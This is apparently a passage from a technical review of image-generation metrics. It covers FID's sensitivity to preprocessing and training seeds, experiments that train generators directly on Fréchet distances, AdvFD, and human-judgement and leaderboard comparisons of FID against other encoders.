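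Shrinking the same face photographs from 1,024 pixels across in two ways, once with correct blurring and once with the PyTorch method, produced two sets with an FID of 4.36 between them, although it should have been zero. A StyleGAN2 face model scored 2.98 when both real and generated images went through the correct method, and 7.45 when only the generated ones went through the PyTorch method. This mismatch can easily happen when one group publishes the mean and covariance for the real images and another computes those for the generated images with different software.

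Saving photographs 256 pixels across as JPEG files at quality 75, a common default, gave an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, though the two look the same to a viewer. Compression can also improve the score. Parmar and colleagues lightly compressed the images generated by a StyleGAN2 model trained on JPEG photographs of churches, and FID fell from 4.00 to 3.48 because the model had not fully learned to reproduce the compression artefacts in its training data.

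Using one pipeline throughout makes these effects consistent, but they may not be the same size for every checkpoint. When Parmar and colleagues scored the checkpoints of a model that turns horses into zebras, the choice of resizing method could change which checkpoint had the lowest FID.

### Training the same model 25 times

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred networks on ImageNet to measure how much FID varies by chance. All were Scalable Interpolant Transformers (SiT), which learn by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion training. At each training step, the program mixes a real image with fresh random noise, and the network learns the direction from noise to images.

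The main experiment used SiT-B/2, the second smallest of four model sizes. The researchers trained 25 networks for 400,000 steps each, with the same recipe but different training seeds. From each network they generated ten sets of 50,000 images without guidance, using different sampling seeds. They computed an FID for each set, 250 in total.

The average FID was 34.74, and individual results ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.137 among the ten samplings of one network and 0.438 among the averages of the 25 networks, so retraining moved FID 3.2 times as much as resampling. An error bar calculated by resampling a single network therefore leaves out the larger source of variation. Averaging ten samplings reduces the standard deviation from resampling to about 0.043 but doesn't change the 0.438 from retraining.

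A training seed determines the network's initial weights, the order of the training images and the noise mixed into them. Dufour and colleagues varied each while holding the other two fixed.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.438 |
| Training noise | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Image order | 0.221 |
| None of them | 0.047 |

The runs in the last row differed because processors working in parallel add numbers in slightly different orders, and the rounding errors build up. The final weights typically differed by 5% to 6%, but FID barely changed. Sampling noise alone accounts for most of the 0.047.

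The order of the three sources is less certain than the table suggests. A standard deviation estimated from 25 networks has a standard error of about 14%, so the data don't clearly show whether training noise or initial weights have the larger effect. Dufour and colleagues infer that the sources overlap because independent effects would combine to about 0.50, more than the observed 0.438, but that difference is also within the uncertainty.

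A separate experiment gives better evidence that the sources of randomness interact. It combined 10 sets of initial weights with 15 pairings of image order and training noise. The set with the best average FID came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, and most sets ranked in the best three in some pairings and the worst three in others. A developer who finds initial weights that score well therefore can't count on them to do so again after changing the other seeds.

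### Bigger models and longer training

Dufour and colleagues trained 19 to 25 networks of each size for 2 million steps. As training lowers FID, the variation between seeds falls roughly in proportion.

| Model | Average FID at 200,000 steps | Average FID at 2 million steps | Standard deviation at 2 million | As a share of FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-S | 71.2 | 41.1 | 0.31 | 0.74% |
| SiT-B | 46.2 | 23.3 | 0.29 | 1.24% |
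| SiT-L | 28.9 | 14.8 | 0.25 | 1.72% |
| SiT-XL | 27.5 | 14.5 | 0.20 | 1.42% |

They evaluated 19 checkpoints for each size. Over all 76 combinations, the standard deviation between networks ranged from 0.74% to 2.06% of the average FID, with a median of 1.30%.

The luckiest SiT-XL network reached the unluckiest one's final FID in only about half of the 2 million training steps. The luckiest SiT-S network needed about 80% of the steps to do the same. Someone comparing single runs could mistake such a difference for the effect of a faster training method.

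The lucky run is hard to identify early. The rank correlation between the networks' order at 200,000 steps and at 2 million was 0.39 to 0.61, depending on the size, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. By 1.1 million steps, the correlation with the order at 2 million was 0.65 to 0.81. Many early leaders end up behind, but an early lead still has some value, so Dufour and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe early selection as nearly random.

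### Tuning guidance for each network

A fixed guidance scale may suit some networks better than others, so Dufour and colleagues also searched for the best scale for each of the 250 combinations of training and sampling seed. They used golden-section search, which tries two settings inside a range, discards the end of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats. Each search took about 14 FID evaluations.

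The average FID fell from 34.74 to 7.42. The standard deviation between networks fell from 0.438 to 0.050, or from 1.26% to 0.67% of the average. Sampling noise was 0.027, so retraining still varied FID 1.9 times as much as resampling did, down from 3.2 times.

The tuning also changed which networks came out best. The rank correlation between the guided and unguided orders was 0.73, and 8 of the 25 networks moved by at least five places. Sampling noise can't explain much of the reordering, because each network's position is based on ten samplings. Some networks rank higher without guidance because others gain more from it.

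Guidance also increased the networks' fidelity and reduced their coverage. Average precision rose from 0.485 to 0.843, while recall fell from 0.314 to 0.135. FD-DINOv2 improved from 708.6 to 289.8, but its relative variation between networks didn't shrink (0.86% before and 0.94% after). The search had minimised FID, so one that minimised FD-DINOv2 might give a different result.

### Other scores, and why recall differs

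An appendix to *The FID Lottery* rescores the 25 unguided SiT-B networks with five other measures, including density and coverage, the nearest-neighbour measures of Naeem and colleagues.

| Score | Average | Deviation between networks | Deviation between samplings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 34.74 | 0.438 | 0.137 | 3.2 |
| FD-DINOv2 | 708.6 | 6.1 | 1.27 | 4.8 |
| Precision | 0.485 | 0.0032 | 0.0028 | 1.1 |
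| Density | 0.442 | 0.0053 | 0.0037 | 1.4 |
| Coverage | 0.224 | 0.0018 | 0.0016 | 1.1 |
| Recall | 0.314 | 0.0012 | 0.0044 | 0.3 |

Recall is the only score that varies more between samplings than between networks. Dufour and colleagues attribute this to recall being the only one of the four nearest-neighbour measures that uses balls centred on the generated embeddings. Each new sampling moves all the balls at once, so many real images can switch together between covered and uncovered.

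The networks may not differ in recall. Averaging ten samplings with a standard deviation of 0.0044 leaves a standard error of about 0.0014, which is as large as the 0.0012 observed between networks.

The longer training runs show a similar pattern. For FID, FD-DINOv2 and density, the rank correlation with the final order approached 0.8 by about 1.4 million steps for most model sizes. Precision and coverage took longer to settle. Recall's correlation stayed below 0.6 at every checkpoint before the last and was sometimes negative early in training. Its relative variation also did not shrink with training for SiT-B and SiT-L, where it was 1.0% to 1.8%. In the 25-network grid it was only 0.4%, a difference the paper doesn't explain. A small change in recall between two checkpoints is therefore especially weak evidence of a change in coverage.

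### Is a gap of 0.3 real?

Suppose one checkpoint has an FID of 15.0 and another has 14.7, each measured once with 50,000 images. Whether chance could explain the difference depends on where the checkpoints came from. The calculation below uses the SiT figures without guidance: 0.4% of FID for sampling noise and 1.3% for training noise. These figures come from one model family, one training method and one dataset, so another kind of model could have quite different noise.

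If both checkpoints come from the same run, the simplest question is whether these two saved networks differ. Only sampling noise matters for that. Each FID has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the difference between two independent measurements has

√(0.06² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.085

The gap is 3.5 times as large, so it is very probably real if the bias is similar for both. A standard deviation of 0.06 is plausible for other models too. Chong and Forsyth scored five GANs 50 times each and found standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.06 for FIDs between 4.3 and 14.6.

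A harder question is whether FID would also fall between those two steps in a new training run. A lucky run tends to be lucky at both checkpoints, so some of the training noise cancels. If the noise has standard deviation σ at each checkpoint and correlation r between them, the change varies from run to run by

σ√(2(1 − r))

With σ = 0.195 (1.3% of 15) and r = 0.8, the standard deviation of the change is 0.12, and a fall of 0.3 would usually recur. With r = 0.4 it is 0.21, so it is less certain that the fall would recur. Judging by the published rank correlations, r is probably higher for checkpoints that are closer together.

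If the checkpoints are instead the final results of two separately trained models, with one run each, the full training noise counts for both:

√(2 × (0.195² + 0.06²)) ≈ 0.29

Two runs of the same recipe would differ by 0.3 or more about 30% of the time, so a gap of 0.3 between single runs is no evidence that one recipe is better. If the average gap stayed at 0.3, it would take about four runs of each recipe to reach the usual 95% significance threshold.

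On their project page, Dufour and colleagues advise treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive. That threshold is too low for comparing two single runs, because their median of 1.3% implies that chance alone produces gaps of up to about 3.6% in 95% of such comparisons.

Choosing the lowest FID from many checkpoints also biases the reported score downward. If 20 checkpoints were equally good, the lowest of their measured FIDs would on average be 1.9 standard deviations below the true value, or about 0.11 in this example. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again with a new sampling seed removes this bias.

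The same arithmetic sets a minimum change for saying that FID and FD-DINOv2 disagree within one run. With one measurement per checkpoint, FID should change by more than about 1.1%, and FD-DINOv2, which has relatively less sampling noise, by more than about 0.5%. Training luck is less likely to cause such a disagreement, at least for SiT-B, because it tends to move both distances together. Ranking the 25 networks by average FID gave almost the same order as ranking them by average FD-DINOv2, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

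## Training a generator on the distance itself

Training a generator to lower FID optimizes the score much more strongly than keeping the checkpoint with the lowest FID, which only selects among models that ordinary training has produced. Every step from the generator's weights to the FID is differentiable, so a training program can calculate how to change each weight to reduce the score. If a generator can achieve a good FID with poor images, this kind of training is likely to produce one that does.

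### Good scores for noise

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) made such images without a generator in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*. They started from random pixels and took 100 optimisation steps to bring the Inception embedding close to that of one ImageNet photograph, then repeated this for other photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID against ImageNet was 1.05. The researchers also changed real photographs to move their embeddings as far as possible. No pixel value changed by more than 0.01, which is too little to see, yet FID rose to 7,929.

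A better formula, such as the sliced Wasserstein distance that Berthet and colleagues recommend, would probably not have detected the noise. Alfarra and colleagues matched the Inception embeddings one by one, so any comparison of the two sets should find them similar. KID was close to zero even for the noise images that Chen made by matching only the mean and covariance.

Adjusting the pixels of each image separately is easier than finding one set of weights that produces such images. In *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) tested the harder case by adding FID to the usual training loss of several GANs. For an SNGAN trained on CIFAR-10, FID on validation images fell from 21.81 to 11.48, averaged over three runs. When they removed the discriminator after 1,000 steps and continued training on FID, the images developed unrealistic artefacts. They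 suggest that the discriminator had been penalising these artefacts.

Training on FID also improved some images. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj took BigGAN, a GAN already trained on ImageNet, and continued training it on FID without its discriminator. A bird with no beak gained something like a beak, and a headless dog gained features such as eyes and ears, but some dogs ended up with two heads. They offer an explanation based on FID's formula. If one coordinate of the embedding responds to heads, the squared difference in means rewards the right average number of heads, whether or not each dog has exactly one.

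### How FD-loss works

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj computed FID from batches of 128 images, which is far too few for a reliable value. Computing gradients through the usual 50,000 images at every step would be impractical. Yang and colleagues' FD-loss estimates the mean and covariance from many recent images but computes gradients only for the current batch of 1,024.

One version keeps a queue of embeddings. At each step, the generator makes 1,024 images, and the program adds their embeddings to the queue and drops the oldest 1,024. It then computes the Fréchet distance for the whole queue, treating the older embeddings as constants.

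The other version keeps running averages instead of individual embeddings. If y is a generated embedding and Q_g is the average of yyᵀ, each step updates

μ_g = β × (previous μ_g) + (1 − β) × (mean of y in the batch)

Q_g = β × (previous Q_g) + (1 − β) × (mean of yyᵀ in the batch)

S_g = Q_g − μ_g μ_gᵀ

The best FID came with β = 0.999, so each new batch counts for a thousandth of the estimate.

The optimal transport map, which the directional Fréchet distance also uses, shows how a statistic of 50,000 images can guide a batch of 1,024. Let T now be the map from the generated Gaussian to the real one. With N embeddings in the queue, the gradient of the distance with respect to one new embedding y is

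(2/N) × (y − T(y))

Gradient descent therefore moves each new embedding y a little towards T(y), where T is the optimal transport map from the generated Gaussian to the real one. The older embeddings are needed only to estimate T. If that estimate is poor, the new embeddings move towards the wrong targets.

Yang and colleagues tested this on pMF-B, a generator with 118 million weights that makes an ImageNet picture in a single pass. The released model had an FID of 3.31. Training on FID with statistics from the current batch alone worsened it to 3.84. Training with a queue of 5,000 embeddings lowered it to 1.05, a queue of 50,000 to 0.89, and the running average to 0.81. The program used real photographs only once, to compute their mean and covariance.

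### FDr and FDr^6

An FID of 0.81 is much lower than the 1.68 of real validation photographs, but some generators trained in the usual way had already scored lower than real photographs. When Yang and colleagues scored published models with a single evaluation program, a dozen had an FID below 1.68, and the lowest was 1.01. Yet in their preference study, even the strongest generator lost to real images.

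These scores don't mean that the pictures are more realistic than photographs. The reference set is ImageNet's training photographs, which the generators also learned from. The validation photographs are a separate collection with slightly different statistics, and about half of their FID of 1.68 is probably sampling bias. Yang and colleagues reached an FID as low as 0.72 by training on it, which is below even the 0.85 that Vashist and colleagues found for 50,000 random training photographs. If the software is comparable, part of the reason may be that the evaluation generates exactly 50 images per class, which makes the sample less random than an ordinary one.

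Yang and colleagues wanted a score that would reveal the remaining gap. They use several encoders, and because raw Fréchet distances have different scales, they divide each one by the distance that validation photographs obtain:

FDr = FD(generated images, training photographs) / FD(validation photographs, training photographs)

FDr^6 is the average of this ratio over six encoders. Validation photographs score exactly 1, and lower is better.

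| Encoder | What it learned from | FD of validation photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet labels | 1.68 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | Filling in hidden parts of images, then ImageNet labels | 56.87 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 14.19 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.04 |
| SigLIP2 | Matching images with text | 0.60 |
| CLIP | Matching images with text | 5.60 |

FDr is a ratio of squared distances between embeddings, and nobody has calibrated it against human perception. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret an FDr of 2 as meaning that generated images are perceptually twice as far from the training set as validation photographs are. Averaging the ratios across encoders also gives most weight to the encoders with the largest ratios. SigLIP2 and CLIP account for about two thirds of the released pMF-B's FDr^6, while Inception accounts for 2%.

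### Training on one encoder and scoring with six

FD-loss works with any encoder, so Yang and colleagues trained copies of pMF-B with different ones. The copies started from the same weights and trained for the same time. None trained with CLIP, so CLIP is a held-out encoder for every row.

| Encoder used in training | FID | FDr for CLIP | FDr^6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
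| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.89 | 13.75 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception cut FID by three quarters. The ratios for the other five encoders also fell, but by much less. The CLIP ratio fell by only 10%.

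Training on SigLIP2 more than doubled FID and more than halved FDr^6. Some of the fall in FDr^6 is automatic, because SigLIP2 is one of the six encoders. But the ratios for DINOv2, MAE and CLIP also fell, by between a third and just over half. The ratios for ConvNeXt-v2 and Inception rose.

Yang and colleagues note that Inception and ConvNeXt-v2 are convolutional networks, while the other four encoders are vision transformers. The two convolutional networks are also the only encoders trained with ImageNet labels, so we can't tell from the table whether architecture or training matters more. An effect of labels would fit Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' earlier finding that FID depends heavily on ImageNet classes.

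From their own inspection of samples, Yang and colleagues concluded that the copy with the lowest FID did not produce the best pictures, and that the copies trained on newer encoders had better object structure. Their preference study tested only models trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, so it doesn't show how people would rank the copies trained on a single encoder.

A model can do well on both FID and FDr^6. The copy trained on three encoders had nearly the lowest FID and the best FDr^6. However, adding Inception to SigLIP2 worsened the SigLIP2 ratio from 3.61 to 6.83.

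### A better FID and a worse average

In some of the experiments, training on the Inception distance lowered FID but made the generator worse as measured by most other encoders. For example, when pMF-B was trained with a queue of 500,000 embeddings, FID fell from 3.31 to 1.22, but FDr^6 rose from 13.70 to 17.67. The ratios for ConvNeXt-v2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP rose, while Inception's fell and DINOv2's fell slightly.

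Yang and colleagues blame stale embeddings, but age can't be the whole explanation. The oldest embeddings in such a queue come from nearly 500 steps earlier, when the generator had different weights. The running average with β = 0.999 uses even older batches, with a weighted average age of about 1,000 steps, four times the average age in the long queue, and it produced the lowest FID of any setting.

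Yang and colleagues also applied FD-loss to JiT-B, a generator with 131 million weights that normally builds a picture gradually, evaluating its network 200 times. The resulting model needs only one evaluation.

| Generator | Network evaluations | FID | FDr^6 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B, as released | 200 | 3.71 | 15.65 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Trained on Inception | 1 | 0.76 | 22.48 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
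| Trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 1 | 1.00 | 5.53 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Validation photographs | – | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

By FID, the version trained on Inception is almost five times better than the released model, but by FDr^6 it is 44% worse. The trained version also uses one evaluation instead of 200. The released models are useless with only one evaluation. JiT-L, a larger version, then has an FID of 292 and an FDr^6 of 215. Training on Inception therefore recovered most of the quality lost by using a single evaluation, but the table shows that FID does not reflect how much was still missing.

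Precision and recall don't reveal the problem either. The version trained on Inception almost exactly matches the validation photographs on both. Its precision is lower than the released model's, but that alone doesn't mean its pictures are worse, since the released model's precision is higher than that of real photographs.

FDr^6 also rose for the two larger JiT models after training on Inception, from 10.73 to 12.75 and from 7.66 to 10.18, but it fell for all six models that already needed only one evaluation (three sizes of pMF and three of a related generator, iMF). Training on FID was thus less reliable when the generator had to change a lot.

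Yang and colleagues also tried to get extreme scores by training pMF-B to improve both the Inception Score and FID, with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for validation photographs, and FID was 2.09, still better than the released model's. But the pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and FDr^6 was 50.66.

### Fréchet hacking

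Gao and colleagues use the term Fréchet hacking for this failure, in which the distance used in training keeps improving while visual quality and the distances from other encoders stagnate or get worse. In their simplest demonstration, they froze the generator, pMF-B, and optimised a single noise pattern, added to every picture, to minimise FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was clearly visible. Adding the same pattern to every picture can't repair a malformed animal or introduce a missing object, so the lower score can't reflect better content.

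They also followed JiT-B while it trained on Inception. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its FDr for Inception fell by 29.4%, while its FDr for CLIP rose by 8.5%. CLIP is the only other embedding Gao and colleagues report for this comparison, and they report only one run. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these opposite changes, since it was under 0.5% for both FID and FD-DINOv2 in tests by Dufour and colleagues.

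The noise pattern shows that visibly damaging images can improve their FID. The JiT-B run shows that training can improve the distance under one encoder while worsening it under another, but the CLIP ratio alone doesn't establish that the later images looked worse.

### An encoder that changes during training

Gao and colleagues blame fixed encoders, because training against them never penalises the errors they discard. Their method, Adversarial Fréchet Distance (AdvFD), keeps SigLIP2, Inception and MAE as fixed encoders and adds a trainable copy of Inception. Training alternates between two kinds of update.

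1. With all the encoders held fixed, change the generator to reduce the sum of the fixed encoders' Fréchet distances plus λ times the trainable encoder's distance. For JiT, λ is 0.1.
2. With the generator held fixed, change the trainable encoder to increase the distance between its embeddings of real and generated images.

If the generator starts making an error that the fixed encoders discard, the second update can make the trainable encoder sensitive to that error, and the next generator update then penalises it. The trainable encoder's role is similar to that of a GAN's discriminator, but it gives each image a vector instead of a single score, and the Fréchet formula compares the vectors of real images with those of generated images.

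AdvFD whitens the trainable encoder's embeddings so that the encoder can't increase the distance just by making them larger. The table compares versions of JiT-B. The last column shows the average FDr over ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, none of which were used in training.

| Training method for JiT-B | FID | FDr^6 | FDr, three other encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
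| The same, trained for longer | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| FD-loss plus a frozen extra copy of Inception | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
| FD-loss plus a GAN discriminator | 0.90 | 5.57 | 8.90 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |

AdvFD improved the average for the three other encoders by 29%. The benefit comes from letting the encoder change, because adding a frozen copy made every score worse. The longer run, which took as long as AdvFD, rules out extra computing time as the explanation. Without whitening, the trainable encoder's outputs grew by several orders of magnitude and image quality collapsed.

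The longer FD-loss run, which Gao and colleagues use to show the limits of fixed encoders, is not a clear case of Fréchet hacking. In Fréchet hacking, the trained distance should keep falling. In this run, FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71, even though Inception, the encoder FID uses, was one of the three it trained on. Unstable optimisation or a conflict among the encoders could explain the rise.

The gains were smaller for generators that already did well. For pMF-H, the largest pMF model, the average for the three other encoders fell from 2.69 to 2.50, still far from the 1.00 of real photographs. Gao and colleagues may also have used those encoders to choose λ, since they compared several values for JiT-B and used the one with the best average for the three. That probably matters little, because every value they tried beat plain FD-loss. They judged the pictures from samples and did not run a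 preference study.

### Models that developers only select by FID

These experiments show that a generator's weights can be trained to exploit a fixed encoder's blind spots. Before them, one could have argued that noise with a good FID existed only as hand-tuned pixels. They don't show that ordinary generators exploit the same blind spots, because choosing a model by FID is a much weaker form of optimisation. A developer might pick the best of 20 checkpoints, whereas FD-loss adjusts more than 100 million weights over tens of thousands of steps, each calculated to lower the score.

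Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between generators trained with FD-loss and those trained without it. Dividing a generator's FDr^6 by its FDr for Inception shows how much worse its average is than its FID. The result ranges from about 4 to 12 for the generators trained without FD-loss, and from about 11 to 50 for the nine trained on Inception alone. Some increase was inevitable, because training on the Inception distance lowers the FDr for Inception almost by definition. Still, the most extreme disagreements come from direct training, so treating them as typical of ordinary models would exaggerate the problem.

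The effects of selecting models by FID can still accumulate. Yang and colleagues describe the field's years of work on FID as an indirect form of gradient descent, in which researchers keep the architectures and settings that lower the score and drop the others. Nobody has measured how much of the progress in FID came from exploiting Inception in this way. One test would be to select the model with the best FID from a large group in the same project, then check whether its advantage under held-out encoders is smaller than the average relation between the scores would predict.

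Projected FastGAN falls between selection and direct training. Its training used an ImageNet classifier, which carried some information about what lowers FID, but did not use FID itself.

FID can also mislead a developer who has not optimised for it. Lee and Kim point out that researchers often accept a faster sampling method as preserving quality if its FID is no higher than the original's. Cutting Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising steps could pass this test on COCO even though ImageReward falls.

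## Comparisons of model families, checked against people and practical tasks

Published tables use FID to rank finished models that may differ in architecture, training method and sampling procedure all at once. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues expected FID to be least reliable in such comparisons. Other scores often rank the models differently, and people's judgements of the images provide independent evidence of which ranking is right.

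### A thousand people judge 41 models

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected images from 41 models trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ faces and LSUN-Bedroom. For each model, they used the checkpoint and settings with the lowest published FID.

Each participant judged one model. After 40 practice images, the participant saw 200 more, half of them real, and called each one real or fake before seeing the next. Participants saw the correct answer after every response and earned a small bonus for each one they got right. At least 25 people judged each model, for a total of 1,036 people and about 207,000 responses. The result for each model is its human error rate, the share of images that people classified wrongly. A rate of 50% would mean that people could only guess.

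| ImageNet model | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| ADMG-ADMU | Diffusion | 4.75 | 26.9% |
| ADMG | Diffusion | 5.58 | 24.8% |
| MaskGIT | Transformer | 5.63 | 18.3% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| RQ-Transformer | Transformer | 9.71 | 22.3% |
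| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |

StyleGAN-XL had the second-best FID, but its images fooled people least often, giving it the lowest human error rate. ADM's FID was four times as high, which is worse, yet its error rate was 13 percentage points higher. The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the order of models with similar error rates is uncertain, but the gap between these two is much too large to be in doubt. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between a good FID and a high error rate is −0.15, or 0.14 without the strongly guided model. In both cases, FID rankings were almost unrelated to how realistic people found the images.

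FID and human judgement disagreed even more on the bedroom models. Diffusion-Projected GAN had the best FID, 1.79, but a human error rate of 14.8%, while ADM with dropout, a diffusion model, had an FID of 2.20 and an error rate of 38.7%. Diffusion models were significantly more realistic than every other type on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the bedrooms. On faces they were about level with GANs, but the comparison included only one diffusion model. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which Inception-based scores agreed well with human judgement.

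Stein and colleagues conclude that FID treats diffusion models unfairly, but part of the unfairness may be that FID favors a narrower group of GANs, those whose discriminator uses a pretrained ImageNet classifier. This group includes Projected GAN, Diffusion-Projected GAN, StyleGAN-XL and the Projected FastGAN that scored too well on faces. On FFHQ, Projected GAN and InsGen, a GAN without such a classifier, both had an FID of 3.46, but their error rates were 12.0% and 25.5%. The classifier can't be the whole explanation, because on bedrooms the original StyleGAN had a better FID than the diffusion model DDPM (2.65 against 5.18) but a lower error rate (21.7% against 26.7%).

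### Does variety explain the disagreement?

People who judge one image at a time measure fidelity, while FID also depends on coverage. A GAN with less realistic images could deserve its better FID if its images were more varied. Stein and colleagues tested this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. It starts from a matrix of the similarities between all pairs of n images, divided by n. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of that matrix,

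Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ_i log λ_i )

A set of identical images scores 1, and a set of n images with no similarity to one another scores n. The researchers computed this score separately for each ImageNet class, with 100 images per class, and averaged the results.

Compared with most diffusion models, GigaGAN had a better FID but matched the variety of the training photographs less closely. Greater variety therefore doesn't explain its better FID. This check used DINOv2 embeddings, which the researchers went on to recommend, so it is not fully independent.

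Low variety does explain the strangest result in the table. DiT-XL/2 with strong guidance had an FID six times that of the standard version, although people found its images slightly more realistic. Its average Vendi score, which measures variety, was 5.6, compared with 14.2 for the standard version and 15.9 for training photographs. Inception embeddings gave the same order (3.3, 5.5 and 6.0). The higher FID correctly reflected a loss of variety that would not have appeared in a score that perfectly followed human error rates.

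People might also mistake unusual photographs for fakes, which would penalise a generator that produces varied images. The researchers compared how often people called each real photograph fake with an estimate of how rare that photograph was. They found no relation for ImageNet or the faces, and a weak one for the bedrooms that disappeared after they removed the 6% of photographs that people most often called fake, some of which were computer renderings.

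### The case for DINOv2

Stein and colleagues computed 17 metrics and compared nine encoders. With Inception embeddings, none of the common metrics correlated strongly with human error rates on the three larger datasets. When the encoder was fixed, the Fréchet distance, its extrapolation to unlimited samples, and the kernel distance that KID uses ranked the models almost identically. As in the tests with Muse, changing the encoder mattered much more than changing the formula.

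Large versions of DINOv2, CLIP and MAE agreed with people much better than Inception did. SwAV also learned without labels but did poorly, so learning without labels is not enough by itself. A smaller version of CLIP did poorly too. Precision is meant to estimate fidelity, but it did not consistently follow human error rates, even with encoders whose Fréchet distance did.

The researchers preferred DINOv2 partly because of heatmaps showing which regions of an image most affected the distance. DINOv2 responded to the main objects and the rest of the scene, while CLIP responded mainly to a few objects and MAE responded widely to textures and shapes. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about what an encoder should respond to. The case for choosing DINOv2 over Inception is stronger than the case for choosing it over CLIP or MAE.

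The agreement with people also has limits. The researchers counted any correlation of 0.5 or more as strong, though a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. They also chose among the encoders using the same models on which they report the agreement, so the agreement might be weaker for new models.

A model could also get a good distance score by copying training photographs, since the copies look real. The researchers searched for generated images that nearly matched a training image pixel by pixel. They found some from most of the CIFAR-10 models, but no conclusive evidence of such copies on the larger datasets. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL/2's ImageNet images closely reconstructed a training photograph without matching its pixels. Copying therefore probably doesn't explain the ImageNet models' good FD-DINOv2 scores.

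### The ImageNet rankings in 2026

By 2026, many models had lower FIDs than the best model in the 2023 comparison, and the metrics also disagreed about models other than GANs and diffusion models. Vashist and colleagues scored a wide range of released ImageNet models using FID, FD-DINOv2 and their own Chamfer distances. The Chamfer distances average how far each generated image is from the nearest real one (fidelity) and how far each real image is from the nearest generated one (coverage). Lower is better in every column.

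| Model | How it generates | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Chamfer fidelity | Chamfer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priming-L | One step | 0.93 | 88 | 60.7 | 54.1 |
| RAR-XL | Token by token | 1.19 | 263 | 67.6 | 56.9 |
| Drifting-L | One step | 1.24 | 213 | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| iMF-XL/2 | One step | 1.48 | 139 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| VAR-d30 | Coarse to fine | 1.63 | 104 | 58.3 | 52.8 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 250 diffusion steps | 1.92 | 109 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
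| StyleGAN-XL | One step (GAN) | 2.09 | 318 | 76.2 | 62.6 |

Drifting-L beats iMF-XL/2 on FID but does worse on every other metric in the table. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 nearly tie on FID, but StyleGAN-XL's FD-DINOv2 is almost three times as high. RAR-XL has a better FID than VAR-d30, but its FD-DINOv2 is two and a half times as high. Chance in sampling can't explain these gaps, because the standard deviations over three sets of images per model were at most 0.06 for these FIDs and about 1 for FD-DINOv2.

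The full leaderboard has 28 entries for models without FD-loss, counting different sizes and step counts separately. The rank correlation between FID and FD-DINOv2 is about 0.57 across all 28 entries, but about zero across the 15 with an FID below 2. Correlations usually weaken when the models span a narrower range, but researchers now compete in this range. FID can still separate weak generators from strong ones, but its ranking of the strong ones barely predicts their ranking on FD-DINOv2.

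In a 2023 study, people's error rates were 15.3% for StyleGAN-XL and 28.6% for DiT-XL/2, which supports the large gap in FD-DINOv2 and contradicts the near tie in FID. The same study also shows that FD-DINOv2 does not measure only realism. BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL had almost equal error rates, but Vashist and colleagues report FD-DINOv2 scores of 743 and 318. The Chamfer coverage of 70.7 against 62.6 suggests that at least part of this gap comes from BigGAN's poorer variety.

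Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2 are too new to be in the 2023 study. Vashist and colleagues find iMF-XL/2 better on Chamfer fidelity in each of the classes they show, but they report no human ratings. The Chamfer distances also use DINOv2 embeddings, so they can't confirm FD-DINOv2 independently. The leaderboard by Yang and colleagues is a better check because it covers the same two models with six encoders. The table gives FDr, in which real validation photographs score 1.

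| Encoder | Drifting-L | iMF-XL/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 2.03 | 1.72 |
| DINOv2 | 10.35 | 7.30 |
| MAE | 6.51 | 6.09 |
| SigLIP2 | 24.12 | 17.02 |
| CLIP | 21.59 | 17.14 |

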